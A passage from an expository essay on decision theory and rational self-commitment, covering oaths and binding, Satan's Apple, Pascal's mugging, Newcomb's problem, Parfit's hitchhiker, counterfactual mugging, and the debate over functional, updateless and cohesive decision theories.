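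Verbeek objects that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will. We also couldn't criticise someone for failing to carry out a genuine decision. If the office worker Ulysses decided to go home but then spent the night drinking with his friends, Shapiro would have to say that he had never really decided.

Verbeek thinks Ulysses' decision gives him a reason to go home. Ulysses expects to judge badly when he is outside the bar with his friends calling to him, so he has good reason to decide beforehand. He then has no reason to reconsider unless he learns something new. Not every predictable change of mind justifies deciding early. Mark, who is eleven, finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys don't. What is good for him will have changed by the time he is sixteen, so he has no reason to think he will judge worse then, and he shouldn't make resolutions about girls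 now.

Critics call this bootstrapping, because it seems to let people create reasons simply by making decisions. The philosopher John Broome tries to avoid it by saying that people who make a decision are required either to carry it out or to give it up, but that the decision creates no reason. On this view, Fiona would be irrational if she still intended to drink and didn't, but she could put that right by changing her mind. Verbeek replies that Broome can't explain why plans should resist reconsideration, since giving one up always satisfies the requirement.

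He also has an example in which a decision does seem to create a reason. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Jane and Peter. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails and to Peter if it lands heads. It lands tails, so fairness now requires her to give it to Jane. If she had assigned heads to Jane and tails to Peter, fairness would require her to give it to Peter.

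Govert den Hartogh accepts a more limited kind of bootstrapping. He compares a past decision to a doctor's orders, which a patient has reason to follow because the doctor is better placed to judge. Verbeek agrees that this comparison may fully explain Ulysses' case, but thinks the mother's decision does more than a doctor's orders would.

The example of the mother is convincing, but her options were equally good until she chose a plan, whereas not drinking is better for Fiona by 10. Den Hartogh's comparison doesn't apply to her either, because at midnight she is no better placed to judge the toxin than she will be in the afternoon. These arguments therefore support rational self-commitment for people who have reason to distrust their later judgement, and for people who choose between equally good plans. To justify drinking, Gauthier and McClennen need the much stronger claim that a decision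 can outweigh a clear and undistorted reason against the act.

Even if a decision gives someone a reason to act, the probability of the act rises only if she responds to that reason when the time comes. Verbeek accepts that a decision also has causal effects, but denies that they are what commits the person. Expected utility, though, depends on those effects. If Ulysses's decision gives him an excellent reason to go home but makes him no more likely to go, it hasn't raised his expected utility.

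### What a sincere oath requires

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, begins with a doubt about whether commitment is useful. If Ana will prefer going to class anyway, a commitment to go seems redundant. If she will prefer staying at home, it seems irrational, because it requires her to act against her preference.

Andreou answers that choices that each seem best at the time can add up to a result the person dislikes. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement may prefer, every month, to spend a little now and save later, because a single month's saving makes almost no difference to her pension. As a result she never saves, even though in every month she would rather have saved throughout than never have saved. Ana's course is similar, since she could easily catch up after missing one evening but not after missing twenty.

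Such a person would benefit from resoluteness, which Andreou defines as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. If rational people can be resolute, paying for a precommitment may be needlessly indirect, and only irrationally irresolute people would need to do it. But those people may be very common, so this is no argument against Ana leaving 500 euros with a friend.

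None of this can affect Ana's expected utility unless she can swear her oath sincerely. The table shows what she must expect on each view about the tired evening in the sixth week. It leaves aside whether sincerity also requires her to believe that she will finish.

| View | What Ana must expect in order to swear sincerely |
|---|---|
| Kavka | She will have good enough reason to go to class that evening, whether from the course itself or from consequences of breaking the oath |
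| Gauthier | Keeping the oath will leave her at least as well off as if she had never made any commitment |
| McClennen | Going to class will be part of the plan that was best from the start, and she will be resolute enough to follow it |
| Bratman | At the end of the course she will be glad if she kept going and sorry if she stopped |
| Holton | She will be able to leave the question closed, and it will be reasonable for her to do so |
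| Verbeek | Her decision will still give her a reason to go, for instance because her judgement will be worse when she is tired |

Ana can probably meet all of these conditions, because finishing the course is worth a great deal to her. Fiona can meet only Gauthier's and, if she is resolute enough, McClennen's. If a perfectly rational agent knew that she was perfectly rational, whichever view is correct would also determine her keeping probability. If Gauthier is right, Fiona's would be 1, and intending to drink would be worth 90. If Kavka is right, she has no sincere intention to drink, so there is no keeping probability to put into the formula.

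Ana isn't perfectly rational, so even if she meets the conditions, she must use past behaviour to estimate the probability that she'll keep her oath. Suppose her figure of 0.8 comes from people who meant their oaths. If she says the same words while privately planning to see how she feels in the sixth week, that figure doesn't apply to her, and she should put her probability of finishing closer to 0.3. It might be higher if she would be ashamed to face her sister after dropping out, but then the oath would be working as a penalty.

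## Whether being unable to bind oneself excuses a decision theory

Ana has reason to bind herself because she may be too tired to go to class in the sixth week, and the ex-smoker because the party will cloud her judgement. But an agent without any such weakness can also need to bind herself. Some series of choices would ruin even an agent who never tires, never changes her values and calculates perfectly at every step, though she would be safe if she could bind herself. Philosophers disagree about whether her ruin is a fault in the theory she follows or only a misfortune of her situation.

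### Satan's Apple

The best-known case comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. In Meacham's version, which adds numbers, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Otherwise she stays.

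When Satan offers the first piece, Eve doesn't know which other pieces she will take. Let x be what those pieces are worth if she takes finitely many, and y what they are worth if she takes infinitely many.

| First piece | She takes finitely many others | She takes infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | x + 1/2 | y + 1/2 − 10 |
| Refuse it | x | y − 10 |

Taking the piece leaves Eve better off by 1/2 in either column. Taking the tenth piece leaves her better off by 1/1024 whatever she does about the rest, and the same reasoning applies to every piece. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, even though she can foresee this from the start and could have had 0 by refusing them all.

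The puzzle is easier if Eve has to give Satan a complete list of the pieces she wants. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if one pair of trousers looks best with every shirt and every pair of shoes you own, your best outfit includes those trousers only if you have a best outfit. Eve has no best list, because the first n pieces are worth 1 − 1/2^n and she could always improve a finite list by adding a piece. She has to stop somewhere, and if she is content to come within a millionth of 1, the first twenty pieces are enough.

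### What would save Eve

If Eve could bind herself, she could choose between whole lists of pieces to take, instead of deciding on each offer as it came. At the first offer, she could commit to taking exactly twenty pieces, which would give her almost 1 instead of −9.

No single choice about a piece can do this for her if she regards her choices as independent. Refusing the first piece would lose her 1/2 and wouldn't change her later choices. Announcing that she will stop at twenty doesn't help either. When Satan offers her the twenty-first piece, taking it will still get her a little more apple, and refusing it won't change how many of the rest she takes. Fiona is in a similar position with the toxin once the million is in her account.

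Eve's choices may not be independent, however. If taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. For an evidential decision theorist, her choice need only be evidence of what she will do later. The tenth piece is worth 1/1024, and she loses 10 if she leaves the Garden. Other things being equal, she should therefore refuse that piece, on the evidential view, if taking it would raise her credence that she will take infinitely many by more than about 0.0001. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they don't accept such evidence as a reason to refuse.

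They credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that any causal influence would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose Eve vows to refuse every piece, and at each offer she has an independent chance of one in ten million of giving in. Ana would be very glad to have such a firm resolve. But Eve faces infinitely many offers, so with probability 1 she will give in infinitely often and have to leave. If the chance of giving in halved with each offer, the expected number of lapses would be finite, so she would stay in the Garden with probability 1.

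In another of their cases, the same mathematics can help an agent. Fred has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason to prefer "1", and he says "0" every time. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Fred was irrational if he could, at the start, have formed an intention that would have made winning more likely, but didn't. Even a very weak intention would be enough, since an independent one-in-ten-million chance of saying "1" each time would make him win with probability 1.

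### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't influence her later choices, she is rational to take every piece, and that she suffers because she can't bind herself rather than because she is irrational. Meacham draws a general principle from their discussion, and they confirmed to him that they hold it. This Binding Principle says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

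The principle needs a restriction, which Adam Elga suggested. On one possible theory, people who can bind themselves should maximise expected utility and everyone else should minimise it. This theory gives absurd results only for people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it on that ground. Meacham proposes to apply the principle only to theories whose recommendations depend only on the agent's present credences, her utilities and her options.

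The principle also depends on what binding consists of. On one of Meacham's two conceptions, an agent who can bind herself has extra acts, and on the other she has extra willpower. Even perfect willpower would not help Eve as long as she maximises expected utility at every offer. She might plan to stop at twenty pieces, but taking the twenty-first has the higher expected utility, so she would have to stop following the theory to refuse it. An extra act that leads straight to twenty pieces would let her follow the theory and still be safe, because she would never have to choose about the twenty-first.

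Meacham uses decision trees to make the idea of extra acts precise. A decision problem consists of an agent's present credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy picks one act for every possible decision problem. In a decision tree, each branching point is a decision problem and each branch from it is an act. To form the binding closure of a tree, Meacham adds a binding act at every branching point for each comprehensive strategy. Each binding act leads to the same outcome as following its strategy from that point on, at least in the respects that matter.

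Eve's original tree has two branches at each offer, for taking the piece and refusing it. In its binding closure, the first offer also has a branch that leads straight to twenty pieces and life in the Garden, another that leads to twenty-one, and so on. On this conception, an agent can bind herself if her tree is the binding closure of some tree. Meacham also allows for partial binding, as when Eve rules out taking any piece after the twentieth but leaves herself free to decide about the first twenty.

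### What else the principle would excuse

The principle would protect causal decision theory in a longer version of Death in Damascus suggested by the philosopher Reed Richter. The man is in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. If he is still outside then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is tired and thirsty and wants to arrive soon.

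As in the original case, each city looks worse to him as he becomes more confident of ending up there, so he keeps turning round if he follows causal decision theory. He spends four hours going back and forth and heads for the nearer city only when he has no time left. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there. According to the Binding Principle, the wasted hours therefore don't count against causal decision theory.

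One can also ask, as Brian Skyrms did, whether a decision theory recommends itself. Before Satan's first offer, causal decision theory ranks the strategy of taking only the first hundred pieces far above the strategy that its followers will carry out, so it seems not to recommend itself. The mismatch disappears if Eve can bind herself, because as a follower of the theory she will then carry out one of the strategies it ranks highly.

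Causal decision theorists should hesitate to accept this help, though, because the principle helps their rivals more. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theorists usually end up richer than causal ones, and they cite this in favour of their theory. Frank Arntzenius answered with a case in which evidential theorists do worse. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

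A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor and bets on the Yankees, expecting to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, or $7 over the series. An evidential theorist bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7. She prefers that bet whether she hears that she will win or lose, because it would win her $2 instead of $1, or lose her $1 instead of $2.

If both cases count, neither theory can claim that its followers always do better. But an evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so the Binding Principle excuses her losses. It doesn't excuse the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem, because binding can't help her if the predictor made his prediction before she was born. Meacham thus shows that the Binding Principle, which three causal decision theorists have defended, strengthens a leading argument against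 their own theory.

### The comparison with mixed acts

None of this proves that the principle is false, since a causal decision theorist might accept these consequences. Meacham objects mainly by comparing the principle with an earlier attempt to defend causal decision theory against cases like Death in Damascus. The man's choice in that case tends to become stable if he can perform a mixed act, that is, let a chance event such as a coin toss decide where he goes. Someone might therefore argue that an odd result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't perform mixed acts.

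Meacham replies that the man faces a different problem once he has the coin. He now has a randomising device and the will to obey it, and Death, who is otherwise a superb predictor, can't predict how it will land, so his chance of survival rises from almost nothing to one half. That is good for him, but it doesn't settle what he should do without a coin. Omniscience would be good for him too, and nobody thinks we can therefore ignore a theory's strange recommendations to people who aren't omniscient.

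He makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. When a critic complains that the theory leads Eve to disaster, the defender replies that the theory would not have led her there if she could have bound herself. This is true, but it is about an agent with more options than Eve has.

Eve's case differs from those in which a defender could excuse a theory because its followers did badly through ignorance. If a walker leaves her umbrella at home after a reliable forecast of sunshine and gets soaked, nobody blames expected utility theory, because no rule could have done better on her evidence. Eve, however, knows that she will lose the Garden by following her rule. Meacham accepts a weaker principle that reflects this difference: if no decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, a particular rule is not at fault for failing to avoid it.

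The weaker principle doesn't excuse standard decision theory, because other rules do avoid Eve's disaster. A resolute chooser who has planned to stop at twenty pieces will stop, and Meacham's own "cohesive" rule recommends the acts that an agent would have bound herself to at the outset. Meacham insists that Eve's ruin is a fault in standard decision theory, but he doesn't conclude that we should give the theory up. His alternatives have strange results of their own, and even the best theory may well have some faults.

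### In defence of Eve's choices

Arntzenius and colleagues make their conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite row of advisors. Each sits in a separate cubicle, cares only about Eve, and decides whether to accept one piece of the apple for her. Advisor 37 knows he can't affect what the others decide. If only finitely many accept, his piece will get Eve a little more apple without getting her expelled from the Garden. If infinitely many accept, his refusal won't keep her there. It seems clear that he should accept, and if Eve's choices don't influence each other, she is in the same position at the thirty-seventh offer.

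They also deny that an agent can be irrational over a whole series of choices when each choice is rational. People face one decision at a time, and a rule about the whole series would give them no motive to make any particular decision differently. Hedden (2013) offers a related defence in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*. He argues that rationality applies only to an agent's current options, which are the decisions she can make now. A sequence of acts isn't an option in this sense, so preferences aren't irrational just because they lead to a foreseeably bad sequence.

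This also has consequences for money pump arguments. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, minus the money. Philosophers often take such a series of trades, called a money pump, to show that her preferences are irrational. Eve prefers one piece to none, two to one, and so on, but she prefers none to all of them. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) argue in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that people like her are open to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if neither binding nor a theory of deliberation can solve the problem, money pump arguments are invalid.

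Critics of standard decision theory can reply that the advisors could do better without influencing each other. If they all followed the rule "accept the first twenty pieces and no others", Eve would get nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden, and no advisor would have to bind himself or anyone else. But by following the rule, advisor 37 would deprive Eve of a little apple and gain her nothing, since the others would have done the same whatever he did. Gauthier and his critics disagreed in much the same way about whether Fiona should drink the toxin.

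I think the Binding Principle is the wrong way to defend Eve. If taking each piece is the right choice, as the comparison with the advisors suggests, the theory gives the right answer and there is nothing to excuse. If it is the wrong choice, Eve's inability to bind herself doesn't make it right. The principle would also excuse the man in the desert, even though his four wasted hours are much harder to defend one step at a time.

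### Choosing a plan or choosing case by case

Eve would do better to choose a plan at the start than to choose at each offer, but not every agent who faces strange offers would. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues a story by Nick Bostrom in which a mugger offers Pascal 10^18 days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal's credence that the mugger can and will deliver is 10^−16. He values each day at 1 and the wallet at 1, so the offer has an expected value of 100 to him and he hands over the wallet. His friend Arnauld asks whether he would plan today to accept such offers tomorrow, if he could bind himself to the plan.

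Pascal says he would, and he is right if he updates his credences perfectly. For each way a mugger might look, he already has a credence that a mugger who looks like that is honest, and tomorrow he will adopt the credence that fits the mugger he meets. So an offer that will seem good tomorrow already seems good today, supposing he gets it. The best plan is therefore to accept exactly the offers he would have accepted anyway, and he gains nothing by binding himself to it.

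Arnauld then asks what happens if Pascal expects to make mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers look honest enough to deserve a credence of 10^−16 and the other half only 10^−20, but Pascal can't tell them apart and is equally likely to guess either. Whatever he guesses, the credence he ought to have averages about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate and offers enough days to make the deal seem worth 1.5.

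| Pascal's estimate tomorrow | Days on offer | What the offer will seem worth | What it is worth by his credences today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

If Pascal chooses case by case, he accepts both offers. If he plans ahead, he refuses the mugger who seems more honest and accepts the one who seems less honest. His estimate of the first mugger's honesty is as likely to be right as wrong, but if it is wrong, it is far too high and the offer is worth almost nothing. If his estimate of the second mugger's honesty is wrong, it is far too low and the offer is worth 15,000.

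Pascal objects that if he knew his estimates were worthless, he would ignore them tomorrow and keep the credence he has today, so his later choices would again match his plan. Arnauld answers that real estimates are worth something, and that Pascal could also misjudge how much to trust them.

They then consider errors that are equally likely to make an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low. Such errors raise the estimate on average, since the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 times the middle figure. Pascal therefore has a reason to plan on discounting estimates that turn out surprisingly high. But the discount is always finite, so he should still plan to accept some offers if they are large enough.

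Pascal has reason to bind himself because he expects to fall short of his own standards tomorrow, and he can do so without finding fault with expected utility theory. When Meacham asks whether a theory recommends itself, he leaves out people who expect to update badly, change their values or break the rule. An alcoholic's best strategy might be to go to the bar for the atmosphere and not drink, but if she expects to give in once there, she should stay at home.

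Someone who ignores very small probabilities could escape the mugger, but would have to decide when to ignore them. The philosopher Alexander Pruss discusses an example on his blog. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below ε, and an event has probability 2ε. If the event occurs, somebody then rolls a die. Beforehand, the chance that the event occurs and the die shows five or six is two thirds of ε, so she ignores it. Once the event has occurred, the chance of a five or six is one in three, and she can't ignore that. Pruss suggests that she choose a strategy at the start and stick to it, which he thinks is also a good way to handle Satan's Apple. This settles which calculation to use, but an agent who can't bind herself still needs a reason to stick to the strategy after the event has occurred.

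A plan can be better than choosing case by case even when there are only two choices. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a game in which a lottery has fixed the values of two tickets, A and B. Each is worth some power of two in dollars, and neither has a finite expected value. If you learn that either ticket is worth $4, the other is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, so you expect to gain about 57 cents by swapping. The same odds of doubling or halving hold for every value except $1, when the other ticket is certain to be worth $2.

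You learn the value of A and may pay a cent for a swap in which you receive the difference if B is worth more and pay the difference if B is worth less. Someone then erases your memory of A's value, tells you the value of B, and offers you the reverse swap for another cent. Each swap looks favourable when you decide on it, but the two cancel out and you lose two cents. If you can bind yourself before the game, you will decline both.

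The same problem can arise without memory loss. Suppose two friends agree to share their winnings equally and go into separate rooms, where one learns the value of A and the other the value of B. Each may pay a cent for a swap like the ones above, and each expects to profit by it. They have no conflict of interest and can both foresee that they will lose two cents between them. If they don't value keeping agreements for its own sake, according to causal decision theory each should pay for the swap even if they have promised each other not to.

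## When others respond to what the agent will do

Ana's oath benefits her only through what she does later, because nobody treats her differently according to whether they expect her to finish the course. But people often act on their forecasts of one another. A bank refuses a loan to someone it expects to default, and Schelling's union can avoid a strike because the employer believes the union would strike. In such cases, the probability of an agent's act matters before the agent acts, and it can matter even if the occasion for the act never comes.

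### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Gwen can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. Last night a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Gwen cares only about the money and values every dollar equally.

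If she takes one box, she can be 99% confident that the million is in it. If she takes both, she can be only 1% confident. The evidential expected utilities are

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. A causal decision theorist answers that the million is either there or not, and that Gwen can't change this now. If m is her credence that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000m and taking both is worth $1,000,000m + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is.

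With these amounts, the evidential theory favours one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. MacAskill notes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that any predictor who does better than chance can create a problem of this kind.

When evidential theorists point out that they end up richer, causal theorists typically reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that the causal theorists' position is consistent. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that being richer doesn't vindicate the evidential theory, because its followers' success doesn't generalise to other problems.

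### An oath before the prediction and an oath after it

Suppose Gwen hears about the boxes a day early, before the predictor has studied her. If she can bind herself to take one box, she should. The predictor can detect her commitment, which causes him to expect her to take one box and to put the million in it. Her expected payoff rises from $11,000 to $990,000, and both theories count the whole rise as a gain.

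In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls this uncontroversial, although he thinks taking both boxes is the rational choice. He reconciles the two views by saying that a person who has bound herself no longer chooses, so Gwen will carry out her plan like an automaton when the time comes. On his view, a rational agent may therefore end up taking one box, but she can't rationally decide to do so.

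An oath would leave her free to take both. Suppose the predictor foresees, with his usual accuracy, whether she will keep it, and let k be her keeping probability. The million is in the box with probability 0.99k + 0.01(1 − k), and she collects the extra thousand only if she breaks her word. An early oath is therefore worth

11,000 + 979,000k

If k is 0.8, this is $794,200. But when Gwen sits down in front of the boxes, she will gain $1,000 by breaking the oath, much as Fiona gains by pouring the toxin away. If she follows causal decision theory and chooses afresh, k is 0 and her oath is worth nothing. She could solve this by agreeing beforehand to pay a friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She would then prefer one box on either theory, so she would never have to pay.

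Now suppose that Gwen swears only after the predictor has closed the box. Her oath can't change what's in it. On the causal theory, the oath can only make her more likely to leave $1,000 behind, so she shouldn't swear. An evidential theorist who would otherwise take both boxes should welcome the oath, because people who take one box usually find the million. If Gwen is certain to keep the oath, swearing has an evidential expected utility of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for not swearing. These figures are the same as for binding herself a day early, when she could still influence what went into the box.

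### When the prior probability changes the payoff

An oath sworn after the prediction can be correlated with a full box only if the predictor foresaw the oath. Suppose Gwen will take one box if she swears and both if she doesn't, and her prior probability of swearing is 0.2. Before she swears, her credence that the million is there is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206. Afterwards it is 0.99. By the 1/p limit, swearing can raise her credence at most fivefold, so she couldn't reach 0.99 unless she had started with at least 0.198. She can therefore be this confident after the oath only if she thought beforehand that the predictor might already have filled the box because he expected her to swear.

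This is easier to see with predictors who know less. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An Englishwoman who swears a late oath can't expect such a predictor to have anticipated it. Now suppose the predictor knows only the proportion p of people like Gwen who swear such an oath, and puts p × $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Gwen also knows p.

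| Probability of swearing, p | Gwen gets if she swears | Gwen gets if she doesn't | Average before she has settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $200,000 | $201,000 | $200,800 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |

In every row, Gwen loses $1,000 by swearing. Even an evidential theorist would advise her not to, because she already knows what the box contains and her oath gives no further evidence about it. Yet each extra percentage point of p adds $9,990 to her average payoff. The predictor pays Gwen according to her p, so it changes what she gets from either choice, whereas Ana's p affected only her baseline.

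Gwen would do best by being the sort of person who probably swears, and then not swearing. But if everyone like her reasons this way, hardly any of them will swear, and the predictor will put almost nothing in the box.

### The hitchhiker and the coin

In a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert and has no money with her. A driver will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive, though he can't make her pay. Suppose his predictions are right 99% of the time and she values her life at $1,000,000. Her expected value is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 if she binds herself to pay, but only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 if she is certain not to.

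The hitchhiker has to commit to paying before the driver predicts what she will do, while she still doesn't know whether he will take her. Once she is at the cash machine in the city, neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives her a reason to pay. Paying can't cause her rescue, and it isn't evidence of it, since she already knows that she is safe.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent must commit while knowing even less. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses her $100. Unlike the hitchhiker, who is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, someone who pays after tails never receives anything for it.

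She must therefore judge the commitment using the credences she had before she learned the result. This is harder to imagine if the coin is deterministic and could never have landed heads, because she would have to take the point of view of someone who didn't know enough about the world to rule heads out.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Gwen, the hitchhiker and the person who has seen tails would all have bound themselves beforehand if they could have. According to several theories, they should act as if they had done so.

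Meacham's cohesive decision theory is the simplest to state. An agent following it ranks comprehensive strategies, which pick an act for every decision problem she might face. If S is such a strategy,

Cohesive expected utility of S = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum is over the possible worlds w. The term ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is the utility she initially assigns to w. As with ordinary expected utility, the supposition can be evidential or causal. The agent then does what the best strategy prescribes for her situation.

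She still uses what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. But new evidence never changes her view of which strategy is best. Unlike a resolute chooser, she doesn't need to have adopted a plan earlier.

The evidential version of the rule differs from evidential decision theory when both of Gwen's boxes are transparent. Someone who can see the contents learns nothing more about them from her own choice, so evidential and causal theorists take both boxes whatever they see. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the large box empty. By Gwen's initial credences, a strategy of taking only the large box, whatever it contains, is worth $990,000, and a strategy of taking both is worth $11,000. So if she follows the rule, she will take only the large box, even if she can see that it is empty.

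Meacham counts this among the rule's counterintuitive results. Another is that an alcoholic should go to the bar even if she expects to drink there, because the formula evaluates each strategy on the supposition that the agent follows it. This in effect sets the probability that she will follow her strategy to 1, which is the possibilist's mistake about Professor Procrastinate.

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached similar recommendations through different reasoning in their functional decision theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an agent should consider which output of her decision function would have the best results, instead of which physical act would. The same function can run in more than one place. If the predictor simulates Gwen, he runs her function too, so if its output were "one box", he would have predicted one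 box.

The theory also covers people who merely think alike. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes two prisoners who are clones and care only about their own sentences. Each gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Causal theorists confess, since each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever her clone does. Functional theorists stay silent, because each supposes that her clone, who has the same decision function, would choose as she does.

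In updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed, an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior credences, which she doesn't update when comparing policies. The researcher Abram Demski regards "functional decision theory" as an umbrella term that includes this approach. Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023) that the cohesive and functional theories agree with the evidential one in the original Newcomb's problem. They differ from it when the agent already knows what the predictor did.

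### Which prior to use

An agent who follows these theories needs a set of credences for judging her strategies. Meacham considers using the first credences she ever had, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, though philosophers disagree about whether these are the same for everyone. He also mentions the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

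Which prior an agent uses can determine what she should do. In counterfactual mugging, paying is a worthwhile policy only if her prior credence in heads is above 1/101, or about 0.01. Even after seeing the coin land tails, someone who began with a credence of 0.5 should pay, while someone who began with 0.005 should not.

MacAskill objects to relying on a prior at all. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her prior she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that her options are policies, and the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado" even by her prior. This reply works for sandwiches because nobody else reacts to her policy. It also shows that the prior makes a difference only in special cases such as the mugging.

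People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable according to her initial credences instead of her present ones. He replies that anyone who asks this is assuming the standard theory's account of what is reasonable. He says the cohesive theory is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively right verdicts. That is a fair standard, but it means that any case in which the theory's verdict looks terrible counts against the theory.

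A prior can also leave out possibilities that the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose Gwen resolves never to pay a blackmailer, having considered only blackmailers who choose victims they expect to pay. Later she learns that some blackmailers threaten everyone, so refusing doesn't deter them. If she keeps judging from her original prior, she will refuse them too. Or she can ask what she would have resolved if she had known about them, and pay.

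The second approach seems more sensible, since Gwen never weighed this kind of case. But an agent who may reinterpret her commitments is easier to exploit, because a clever blackmailer can try to look like an exception. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) doubts that Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) succeed in freeing agents from their earlier selves' uninformed commitments.

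### Choosing the bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. Gwen must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put the bomb in the left box if he expected her to take the right one. He makes one mistake in 10^24 predictions. He left a note saying that he expected her to take the right box. Gwen has a happy life, and she is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone else.

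Causal and evidential theorists pay the $100, while a functional theorist takes the left box, which contains the bomb. Taking the left box is an excellent policy when judged by the prior, because it nearly always saves $100. If burning to death is as bad for Gwen as losing ten billion dollars, a 10^−24 chance of it has an expected cost of 10^10 × 10^−24 = 10^−14 dollars.

MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one. Gwen violates it if she takes the bomb.

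He doesn't specify what the simulated Gwen saw. If she saw an empty left box, a better policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left contains a bomb. A follower of updateless decision theory would then pay the $100 and live. Schmied removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor asked what Gwen would do if she saw the bomb.

Demski defends choosing the bomb. He holds that a decision problem should come with some account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by the odds in that account. On those odds, Gwen burns only if an almost impossible error occurs. Critics can accept this and still say that Gwen, looking at the bomb, is making a single choice whose outcome she knows, not choosing a policy for every situation she might have faced.

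Some defenders suggest that Gwen might be the simulation, so taking the left box would save the real Gwen $100. That would be a good reason to take it, but a causal theorist could accept the same reason. It also no longer applies if the predictor doesn't use a simulation, and in Schmied's version he may not.

The policy also saves money only for someone who would go through with it. If there is only a 0.1 chance that Gwen is such a person, she should expect to save $10, because the predictor will usually foresee that she would back out.

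### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz regards the functional theory's advice about blackmail as insane. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain she will never meet another blackmailer. The theory advises her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz replies that she has already received the threat, so avoiding it isn't one of her options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

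He also doubts that the theory is complete enough to apply. The output of Gwen's function is a mathematical fact, so to evaluate a different output, she has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Gwen reasoned the same way, she could conclude both that the million is there and that it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they haven't worked out an account of such suppositions.

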